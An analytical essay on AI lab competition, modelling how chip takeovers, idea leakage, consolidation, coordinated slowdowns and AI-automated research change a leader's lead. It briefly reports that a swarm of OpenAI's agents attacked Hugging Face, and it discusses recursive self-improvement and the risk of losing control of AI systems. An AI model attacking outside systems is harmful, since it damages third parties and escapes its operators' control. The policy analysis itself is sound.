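If the leader's methods stay the same, doubling its training compute gives it about three months of progress when effective compute grows 15× a year, and about two months when it grows 50×. A leader that keeps twice the compute it would otherwise have had stays two or three months ahead of where it would have been, but the extra compute doesn't move it further ahead each year.

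Few real takeovers would double the leader's compute. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates and assumes the leader still divides its compute among training, experiments and serving users in the same proportions.

| Takeover | Growth in the leader's compute | Gain if effective compute grows 15× a year | Gain if it grows 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gets DeepMind's chips | 1.9× | 2.9 months | 2.0 months |
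| OpenAI gets Anthropic's chips | 1.7× | 2.3 months | 1.6 months |
| OpenAI gets xAI's chips | 1.4× | 1.3 months | 0.9 months |
| Anthropic gets xAI's chips | 1.5× | 1.8 months | 1.3 months |
| OpenAI gets the chips of all four others | 3.5× | 5.6 months | 3.9 months |

The gain would be larger if the leader took the chips without the rival's customers. Suppose two companies of equal size each use half their compute to serve users. If one takes over the other's chips and customers, its compute for research and training doubles, which is worth about three months at the slower growth rate. If it takes only the chips and the customers go elsewhere, that compute triples, which is worth about five months.

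In either case, the leader has to adapt its software to the new chips and complete a training run before it sees a result, which may take another three months.

### The gain from faster research

Extra chips can also speed up research. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates the inputs of research to its output. In its simplest form,

research speed = K^0.5 × L^0.5

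where K is research compute and L is labour, both measured relative to their present level. Research speed here means the growth rate of A, the accumulated efficiency gain from better methods and data. If the leader doubles K and keeps the same researchers, its speed rises to 2^0.5, or 1.41 times the old one. If both double, so does the speed.

If a leader's methods normally become 3 times as efficient each year, progress at 1.41 times the speed would make them 3^1.41, or 4.7, times as efficient in a year. That is 1.6 times the efficiency they would have reached without the extra chips. At the slower growth rate of effective compute, this gain equals about two months of progress, in addition to the three months from larger training runs.

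Company accounts suggest that the exponent of 0.5, a round number, isn't far off. A company that gets as much research as possible for its money spends a share of its budget on each input equal to that input's exponent. Epoch AI lists $142 million of R&D compute and $48 million of staff costs at MiniMax for the first nine months of 2025, and $183 million and $72 million at Zhipu for the first half of that year. After subtracting the estimated cost of final training runs, compute makes up about 70% of the total at both. At Anthropic, the share is at least about 55% if a tenth of its R&D compute went to final runs. (This is a minimum because Epoch couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.) With exponents of 0.55 to 0.7, doubling research compute would make research about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast.

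This extra speed would probably fade. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general formula:

research speed = θ × A^(φ − 1) × (research effort)^λ

Research effort combines compute and labour, and θ is a constant. If φ is less than 1, new methods become harder to find as A grows. If λ is less than 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed, because, for example, two teams look for the same thing.

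If a takeover raises the leader's research effort 1.41-fold, and that effort then keeps growing at the same rate as before, the leader moves faster for a while but also reaches the harder problems sooner. Its speed returns to normal once A is 1.41^(λ / (1 − φ)) times what it would otherwise have been. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill estimate this exponent, the return to research, at 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The lasting gain in efficiency would then be 1.5 to 1.9 times, which equals two to three months of progress if effective compute grows 15× a year, or one to two months if it grows 50×.

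In total, taking over an equally large rival's chips would therefore put the leader about five or six months ahead of where it would have been, or three to four months if the field moves faster. These estimates of the return to research rest on limited data, and the calculation ignores anything the leader loses when its rival stops working.

### Can compute replace researchers?

Extra chips might achieve much less than this if the leader has too few people to design experiments and interpret the results. Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of labour rises 1% relative to compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost uses σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but if it is near 0 they have to grow together, and the scarcer one limits how much research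 gets done.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate, σ = 2.58, means that compute replaces labour easily.

They then tried a version of the model that accounts for the scale of experiments. A method for a large model may need testing at close to full size, so experiments take more compute as models grow. This version therefore uses the number of experiments the company can run at that scale, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra experiments are useless without more researchers.

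The disagreement matters less for a takeover than for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate. The table shows research speed when compute grows and the number of researchers stays the same, with the two inputs weighted equally and λ set to 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed with 2× the research compute | Speed with 3.5× the research compute |
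|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 2.10 |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 1.41 | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a doubling, the gain stays between 1.33 and 1.47 unless σ is quite close to zero. But if the second version is right, a takeover wouldn't speed up research at all. A leader that doubled both its training and research compute could run only as many near-full-size experiments as before. If it kept its training runs the same size, it could run twice as many, but it wouldn't have enough researchers to use the extra ones.

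Neither estimate is strong. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments in advance, and they warn it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, which suggest that most R&D compute went to things other than final training runs.

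σ is probably not zero, since researchers can test many ideas in small models, as they did with Muon. But nobody has measured σ well enough to rule out a serious shortage of researchers.

AI models could relieve that shortage. In Whitfill and Wu's model, labour includes human researchers and any AI systems good enough to replace them, and the number of such systems depends on how many chips are available to run them. Once AI does most of the research, a rival's GPUs would supply both labour and compute for experiments, and doubling compute would nearly double research speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces human researchers but deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't show whether experiments would become the next constraint.

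Better methods improve the models, and better models help researchers find more methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this feedback could sustain itself. In their model, progress would accelerate without any further growth in staff or compute if each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers say AI helps them, though it has been rising.

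Below the threshold, a takeover gives the leader a limited head start, as in the calculation above. Above it, the head start could grow instead of fading, because the leader would reach the next improvement sooner and use it to find the one after that. A lead of a few months would then matter much more than it does today. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both numbers are very uncertain. They ask AI companies to publish how they divide R&D spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models. Those figures would also help show what a rival's chips are worth.

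### Losing the rival's ideas

The calculation so far assumes that the leader finds all its methods itself. In practice, some come from elsewhere, and a takeover may end the research that produced them. The formula below is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs.

Let s be the share of the leader's software progress that it makes in-house, measured in doublings of efficiency. The rest, 1 − s, comes from outside, and the rival supplied a share r of it. After the takeover, the in-house part runs 1.41 times as fast and the rival's contribution disappears:

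new speed = s × 1.41 + (1 − s) × (1 − r)

If the rival supplied 40% of the leader's outside ideas (r = 0.4), taking over its GPUs would speed up a leader that makes 60% of its progress in-house (s = 0.6) to 1.09 times its old speed. At s = 0.3, the leader would slow to 0.84 times its old speed. It would break even near s = 0.49, or at about s = 0.19 if the rival supplied only a tenth of the outside ideas.

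On the wake view, s is high and the leader has little to lose. On the common-stock view, s could be low enough that a takeover would slow the leader's research. Together, the leading developers have probably made more than half of all efficiency gains, but each one's share must be smaller, and a close rival may well have supplied much of the rest.

A leader whose research slowed would still benefit for some time from having more training compute. If software normally improves 3× a year, working at 0.84 of the old speed sets the leader back about three quarters of a month each year, so the three months gained from larger training runs would last about four years. If software improves 10× a year, the gain would be two months and would last about two years.

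The formula may also overestimate the loss, since other developers might find the rival's methods a few months later. The loss would start slowly, because methods the rival had already discovered would keep spreading for a while.

If the rival's staff come too, the leader doubles both its research compute and its labour, so the in-house part runs twice as fast. With r = 0.4, the leader's overall speed becomes 1.44 times what it was at s = 0.6 and 1.02 times at s = 0.3. At about s = 0.29, it is no faster than before. The leader would also get all the rival's unpublished methods at once, including records of what failed.

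This assumes that the two teams work as well together as they did apart. If they duplicate each other's work and λ is 0.7, doubling both inputs makes in-house research only 1.6 times as fast. At s = 0.6, the leader's speed is then 1.21 with the staff and 1.00 without them. Some of the staff might also refuse to join the leader, and a competitor could hire them and gain the rival's knowledge.

### Which lead gets longer

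Suppose the closest rival is two months behind the leader and the next competitor is six months behind. If the leader absorbs the closest rival, its lead grows from two months to six, even if its own models don't improve. Doubling its training compute could add another two or three months.

The six-month gap existed before the takeover, so the takeover itself does not leave the remaining competitor worse off in absolute terms. That competitor could be better off if it hires some of the absorbed company's researchers or takes over its customers, or worse off if it had relied on that company's published methods.

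The two or three months the leader gains from faster research are less secure against that competitor than the gain from larger training runs, because methods can leak.

If the leader were American and absorbed another American company, it would remove a competitor that may have been only weeks or a couple of months behind. Its lead over the Chinese developers would grow only as much as the added chips sped up its own progress.

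### Anthropic and Colossus 1

The closest real case so far is Anthropic's agreement to rent chips from xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the compute at Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts this at the equivalent of 276,000 H100s.

This adds 23% to the 1.19 million that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had divided the added compute between research, training and users in the same way as the rest, it would have gained about 0.9 months of progress at the slower growth rate or 0.6 at the faster one, and its research would have run about 11% faster. The real gain was probably smaller, because Anthropic's other compute had also grown by May.

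On the day it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for paying subscribers and raised limits for customers who build software on its Opus models. It didn't present the deal mainly as a way to train better models, but the deal could still have helped its research by freeing up chips elsewhere.

Moving Colossus 1 from xAI to Anthropic could have widened the gap between the two companies by much more than it advanced Anthropic alone. Colossus 1 was almost half of xAI's compute at the end of 2025, so the move would have raised Anthropic's compute from about 1.9 times xAI's to 4.3 times. If that had affected both companies' training runs equally, it would have added two and a half to three and a half months to Anthropic's lead over xAI, but less than a month to its lead over anyone else.

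But xAI probably gave up less than this suggests. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Musk as saying that xAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into communication delays between Colossus 1 and its other data centres, and that the chips at the different sites didn't match well. Colossus 1's chips were therefore less useful to xAI for large training runs than their number implies. Anthropic may have found them easier to use for serving customers, since each request needs only a few chips.

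xAI also kept doing research. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports that it was training its next model, Grok-5, at Colossus 2, and that SpaceX said it had enough compute for its own needs. In the leakage formula, r is therefore close to zero in this case. Anthropic got the chips without losing any ideas that might reach it from xAI.

A rival that rents out its GPUs can use the income to buy new chips, so renting may strengthen it in the long run. The companies expanded the deal several times. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month, up from an initial $1.25 billion, once it had all the contracted capacity in December 2026. It expected to pay up to $120.5 billion in total by 2029. Epoch AI reported in May that xAI aimed to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, more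 than twice what all of xAI had at the end of 2025.

Rented chips are also easier to lose than bought ones. From early 2027, either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Musk has said that SpaceX may take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, which Willison calls a new supply chain risk. A leader that has to give back a fifth of its chips loses the added training compute but keeps any methods it discovered with those chips.

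### Moving chips by government order

A government could move the trailing companies' compute to the leader. The American government does this in one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, as it slows down the race. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the scenario, says on its *About Us* page that it drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises. The scenario is therefore a considered guess about what officials might do, but it isn't evidence of how much the leader would gain.

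By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI would have had 3.5 times as much compute at the end of 2025 if it had received the chips of the other four large American developers. Its share of the world total would have risen from about 11% to 38%, assuming 16 million H100-equivalents were running. This would have been worth four to six months of progress. Under the simple production function, the increase in research compute would also have made OpenAI's in-house research 1.9 times as fast.

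But four companies would have stopped contributing ideas. If they had supplied 80% of what OpenAI learned from outside, OpenAI's overall speed would have been 1.2 times its old speed at s = 0.6, but only 0.7 times at s = 0.3. To avoid this loss, the leader might also need many of their researchers.

The lead over the next competitor would grow much more than these figures suggest, because all the close American followers would be gone. The best Chinese models were probably 4 to 9 months behind in 2026. Adding 4 to 6 months of progress from the extra training compute gives a lead of roughly 8 to 15 months. This overlaps the low end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure by other means, but American companies already had most of that lead.

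Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a similar plan, in which Western countries merge all their work on artificial general intelligence into one project. Forethought expects the combined compute to speed up development, but it doubts that the net effect would be positive.

One objection is that a larger project working closely with the government would probably be more bureaucratic and make decisions more slowly. If doubling research compute makes research 1.41 times as fast, a 29% loss in productivity would cancel the gain. Large AI companies already have some bureaucracy, so only the additional bureaucracy counts toward this loss. Forethought does not estimate how large the loss would be.

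It also predicts that fewer projects would produce less innovation. This is the same problem as the lost ideas in the leakage formula, but it could remain even if every researcher joined the single project. Separate companies can back different approaches, and one can pursue an idea that the others have rejected. A single project could imitate this by letting internal teams compete, though its leadership could still shut down an unpopular approach in every team.

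China's response might matter most. It could combine its own developers' chips, perhaps faster than the United States could. If the leading developers in both countries doubled their compute, the ratio between them would stay the same and neither would gain time on the other. Forethought also raises the possibility that China would try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The American project would then gain chips once but lose future supply.

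Forethought thinks a single project's models might be harder to steal, because the government would help protect them and there would be fewer security systems to attack, but China would also have more reason to try. A successful theft would give China the finished model's capabilities without the cost of training it. The project would still have more chips, which could help it train a better successor.

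Forethought considers the overall case very unclear and leans against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. A longer lead would give the United States more time to slow down at a dangerous stage without being overtaken. But Forethought warns that a government that created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to slow down.

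## What leakage and consolidation do to the pace of progress

A takeover or a block on distillation can lengthen one company's lead without making AI as a whole advance faster. Three speeds matter: the leader's, the followers', and that of the best model any developer has, released or not. The leader's speed is also the best model's speed until the leader slows down enough for another developer to pass it.

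### If the leader stops

Suppose a follower is four months behind and owes half its growth to the leader, and the leader then stops developing new models. The follower keeps its old speed for about four months, because it can still learn from existing papers, models and outputs. By then it has caught up with the leader, so it has nobody to copy and continues at half speed.

The table counts progress in months at the old pace, starting from the level at which the leader stopped.

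| Months after the stop | Leader | Follower | Best available model | Best model if the leader had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 24 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 24 |

After a year, the follower is four months of progress ahead of the stopped leader. It would be eight months ahead if its progress had not depended on the leader. The best available model has advanced by four months, instead of the twelve it would have advanced if the leader had continued. Half of that eight-month loss comes from the follower's initial lag and half from its dependence on the leader.

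The result depends heavily on the share of its growth that a follower owes to the leader, which nobody has measured. The follower would be about seven months ahead after a year if that share were a tenth, but less than one month ahead if it were nine tenths. The initial lag matters too. A follower that started nine months behind and owed half its growth to the leader would be only a month and a half ahead after a year.

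The existing material might also last for more or less than four months. A follower that relied on access to the leader's newest models could slow down at once, and would then need eight months to catch up. But a leader that stopped would probably lose researchers, who would take unpublished methods to its competitors.

The example also assumes that nobody else would ever find the methods the leader would have found. If others found them six months later, the follower would run at half speed for only six months and then return to full speed. It would be five months ahead after one year and 17 months ahead after two, compared with four and ten in the table. So after a one-year stop, it would be hard to tell whether the leader's ideas were irreplaceable or just early.

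If only one American company stopped, the effect would be smaller, because its closest rival may be two months behind and may owe much less than half of its progress to that company. If that share were one quarter, the best available model would still make seven and a half months' worth of progress in the first year.

### Slowing down alone or together

The main 2026 proposals for slowing AI development rely on coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed unilaterally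 only to the first. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training, but taking enough time to make models safe and having evaluators confirm it.

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they ask for preparation and don't call for a slowdown now. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow progress alone.

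Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among companies. All of them might prefer a slower race, but any company that slows down alone risks falling behind.

Leakage makes slowing down less of a disadvantage to the company that does it. If a company pauses for six months and then advances 1.5 times as fast as its rivals by copying what they found in the meantime, it catches up with them a year after it resumes. But its rivals kept working throughout, so progress in the best available model may hardly have slowed.

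The calculation could be different for the United States as a whole if American restraint alone would slow Chinese developers too, as *America First* speculated. The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times suggests this could make AI easier to regulate, because the American government has resisted slowing down for fear of losing its advantage.

Critics reply that followers would catch up and overtake the leaders. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who says that whoever wins AI wins. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei also acknowledges that America's lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down. He therefore wants to combine pacing with chip controls and action against unauthorised distillation, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto,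 in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down.

How long the slowdown lasts matters more than whether one is possible. If followers keep their full speed, a leader can delay its own progress by no more than its lead before they catch up. With a six-month lead, it could delay its progress by six months either by stopping completely for that long or by working at half speed for a year and making six months of progress instead of twelve.

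Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The best Chinese models are probably four to nine months behind, so the present lead is too short to cover that delay if Chinese developers can keep going at full speed. Anthropic hopes to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be long enough.

Followers that slow down along with the leader would also help. If they fell to three quarters of their old speed as soon as the leader halved its own, a six-month lead would last two years and give the leader an extra year. But they would have to slow down immediately. If they can rely on existing models and papers until they catch up, as in the worked example, they will slow down too late to protect the lead. American restraint alone could plausibly gain several months, but gaining a year or two would require an agreement or followers that depend heavily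 on new American models.

China may be hard to persuade. Alberto notes that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, portrayed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance.

*America First* also points out that companies can release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress. Followers can't imitate a model they can't use, so delayed releases would slow them while American developers kept their lead. This might appeal to a government worried about China or the spread of dangerous capabilities. But it wouldn't address Amodei's concern that AI is speeding up its own development inside the companies, because the best model would improve as fast as before.

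### The effects of stopping leakage

Stopping leakage lengthens the lead, so the leader can slow down more without losing it. But it also removes the leader's influence over its followers' speed. If Chinese developers learned to do without American models, an American slowdown would no longer slow them.

The table shows where two followers would stand at the end of a complete stop by the leader. One is the follower from the worked example. The other has lost access to the leader's advances, fallen eight months behind, and then returned to full speed on its own.

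| Length of the stop | Dependent follower, initially 4 months behind | Independent follower, initially 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month ahead | 2 months behind |
| 12 months | 4 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 18 months | 7 months ahead | 10 months ahead |

A leader that stops briefly is better off with a longer lead, but one that stops for more than a year is better off with followers that depend on it. The two arguments for slowing down alone, that America has a long lead and that China relies on American models, therefore partly conflict. Blocking distillation strengthens the first argument and weakens the second.

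According to the Hindustan Times article, American developers may for this reason come to regret cutting off their rivals. ByteDance, which chose to give up distillation, has other sources of revenue and can afford to offer inferior models while it learns to do without it. A smaller company that depends on selling its models may not survive long enough to become independent.

Leakage also affects how much research is worth doing. Suppose a new method would earn its inventor an extra $100 million a month for as long as nobody else has it. If competitors copy it after four months, the inventor earns $400 million, so a project that costs $800 million isn't worthwhile. If secrecy lasts a year, the inventor earns $1.2 billion and the same project is profitable. Better protection could therefore lead the leading developer to spend more on research, and the best available model would then improve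 faster, contrary to the wishes of people who want slower progress.

Economic theory doesn't give a clear prediction, though. A leader that improves its product mostly keeps customers it already has, while a follower with a better product can win customers from everyone ahead of it. Followers may have more to gain from a breakthrough, and a leader that nobody can copy may feel less pressure to find the next one. But in some models of technology races, companies that are far behind give up. Losing access to the leader's methods could therefore make a close follower innovate more and a distant one give up.

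Safety methods also leak, and Amodei wants them to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competitors adopt safety innovations once a company publishes them, and that a company in the lead has more of this influence. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Keeping capability research secret while publishing safety research would avoid some of this conflict, but only where the two can be separated.

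A longer lead also gives the leading company more control over the pace of progress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to industry self-regulation and notes that the company proposing to set the pace is currently ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Kumari, Sam Altman of OpenAI says the two major risks are losing control of AI systems and concentrating too much power in one person or company. A company with a year's lead can use the time to test its models more carefully or to get further ahead, a choice no company has when several are close together.

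### Fewer companies in the race

Consolidation also has mixed effects. A merger prevents two companies from spending money on the same discovery, but it reduces the number of independent attempts.

Suppose three companies each have an independent 30% chance of finding some method in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. That stays the same if the three merge and keep pursuing separate approaches, but if management picks one approach, the chance falls towards 30%, although the extra staff and chips should keep it somewhat higher.

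Duplication wastes the most work on easy discoveries. If each company had a 30% chance of making a discovery, about a quarter of all successes would repeat another company's. If each had an 80% chance, almost three fifths would. A merger therefore saves the most work on methods that every company would soon have had anyway, and it risks losing those that only one team would have found. On the common-stock view, losing those methods would slow the remaining followers as well as the leader.

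Fewer competitors would make it easier to slow down. If absorbing the closest rival extends the leader's lead from two months to six, as in the earlier example, the leader could stop and delay progress in the best available model for six months instead of two. There would also be fewer companies to bring into an agreement to slow down, and less reason to fear that one of them would break it.

However, the merger would at first speed up the best model. Taking over an equally large rival's chips would put the leader perhaps three to six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, if it lost no useful ideas. It would then have to give up that gain just to return to the original schedule. If consolidation is meant to slow AI down, the merged company has to use its lead to do so, and the merger doesn't ensure that it will.

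### When AI speeds up the leader's research

A leader can use its best models for its own research before anyone else has them. This advantage may be harder to copy than a method, because a competitor needs both a similar model and enough chips to run many copies of it.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI divide each kind of task, and a separate Claude-based evaluator rated it on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Anthropic says Claude "leads" work rated AL4, meaning the AI does most of a task from a general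 instruction while people only supervise.

In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, but it did none fully autonomously. Claude, Anthropic's own product, rated its own contribution, so these figures need outside confirmation.

The index also measures how people and AI divide the work, not how fast the work gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, the other 74% would limit the speedup to 1.35×. A larger speedup requires AI to help with the rest of the work too, as it apparently does.

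In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, and also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

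METR's own investigation gives a newer and somewhat higher estimate. A small team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

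METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Employees estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this very weak evidence, because employees answered informal polls with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

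If capability growth doubled, software progress would have to more than double. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of capability growth squares the yearly growth factor of effective compute. Growth of 15× a year, from 5× in compute and 3× in software, would become 225×. With compute still growing 5×, software would have to contribute 45× instead of 3×.

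A jump from 3× to 45× a year seems too large to hold for every skill. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Lorica notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when METR includes other companies' models. At 1.4×, software progress would only have to rise from 3× to about 9× a year.

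The lower figure could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than the field as a whole, which would suggest divergence, or that its growth includes catching up with companies that used to be ahead of it. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the faster trend becomes clear only when analysts include Anthropic's unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, and followers couldn't have learned from their outputs.

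If the leader speeds up and its followers don't, the lag in months will understate how far the followers fall behind. In the table's example, the lag starts at four months and the leader works at twice its old speed for a year.

| Follower's speed (both companies' old speed = 1) | Gap in capability after a year, in months of old progress | Measured lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 months | 8 months |
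| 1.5 | 10 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 2 months |

In the first row, the gap in capability quadruples while the lag only doubles, because the leader makes more progress each month. In the last row, everyone speeds up equally, so the same gap takes half as long to close. If the whole field is accelerating, the gap could therefore widen even while the lag holds steady at three or four months.

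Followers can get some of this extra speed. They can use American coding tools for as long as the companies sell them access, and after some months their own models should be as helpful as the leader's are now. They can also copy ways of organising the work. Anthropic evidently thinks so, because before publication it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that sharing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

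Leakage doesn't give followers more chips. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute can run only a tenth as many equally demanding AI assistants if it devotes the same share of its chips to them. People still direct most of the work, which limits the follower's disadvantage. METR found that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. If it does, followers with less compute will increasingly have less research labour too, and leakage will make up for less of their disadvantage.

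This also makes it harder to define a slowdown. A company could pause its large training runs while its best model continued testing new methods, then apply all of them in the next run. Amodei's November essay proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people. To work, such limits would have to cover how companies use models internally as well as what they train and release. Competitors and governments would also need a way to check compliance without learning the methods, since a sufficiently detailed inspection report could leak them.
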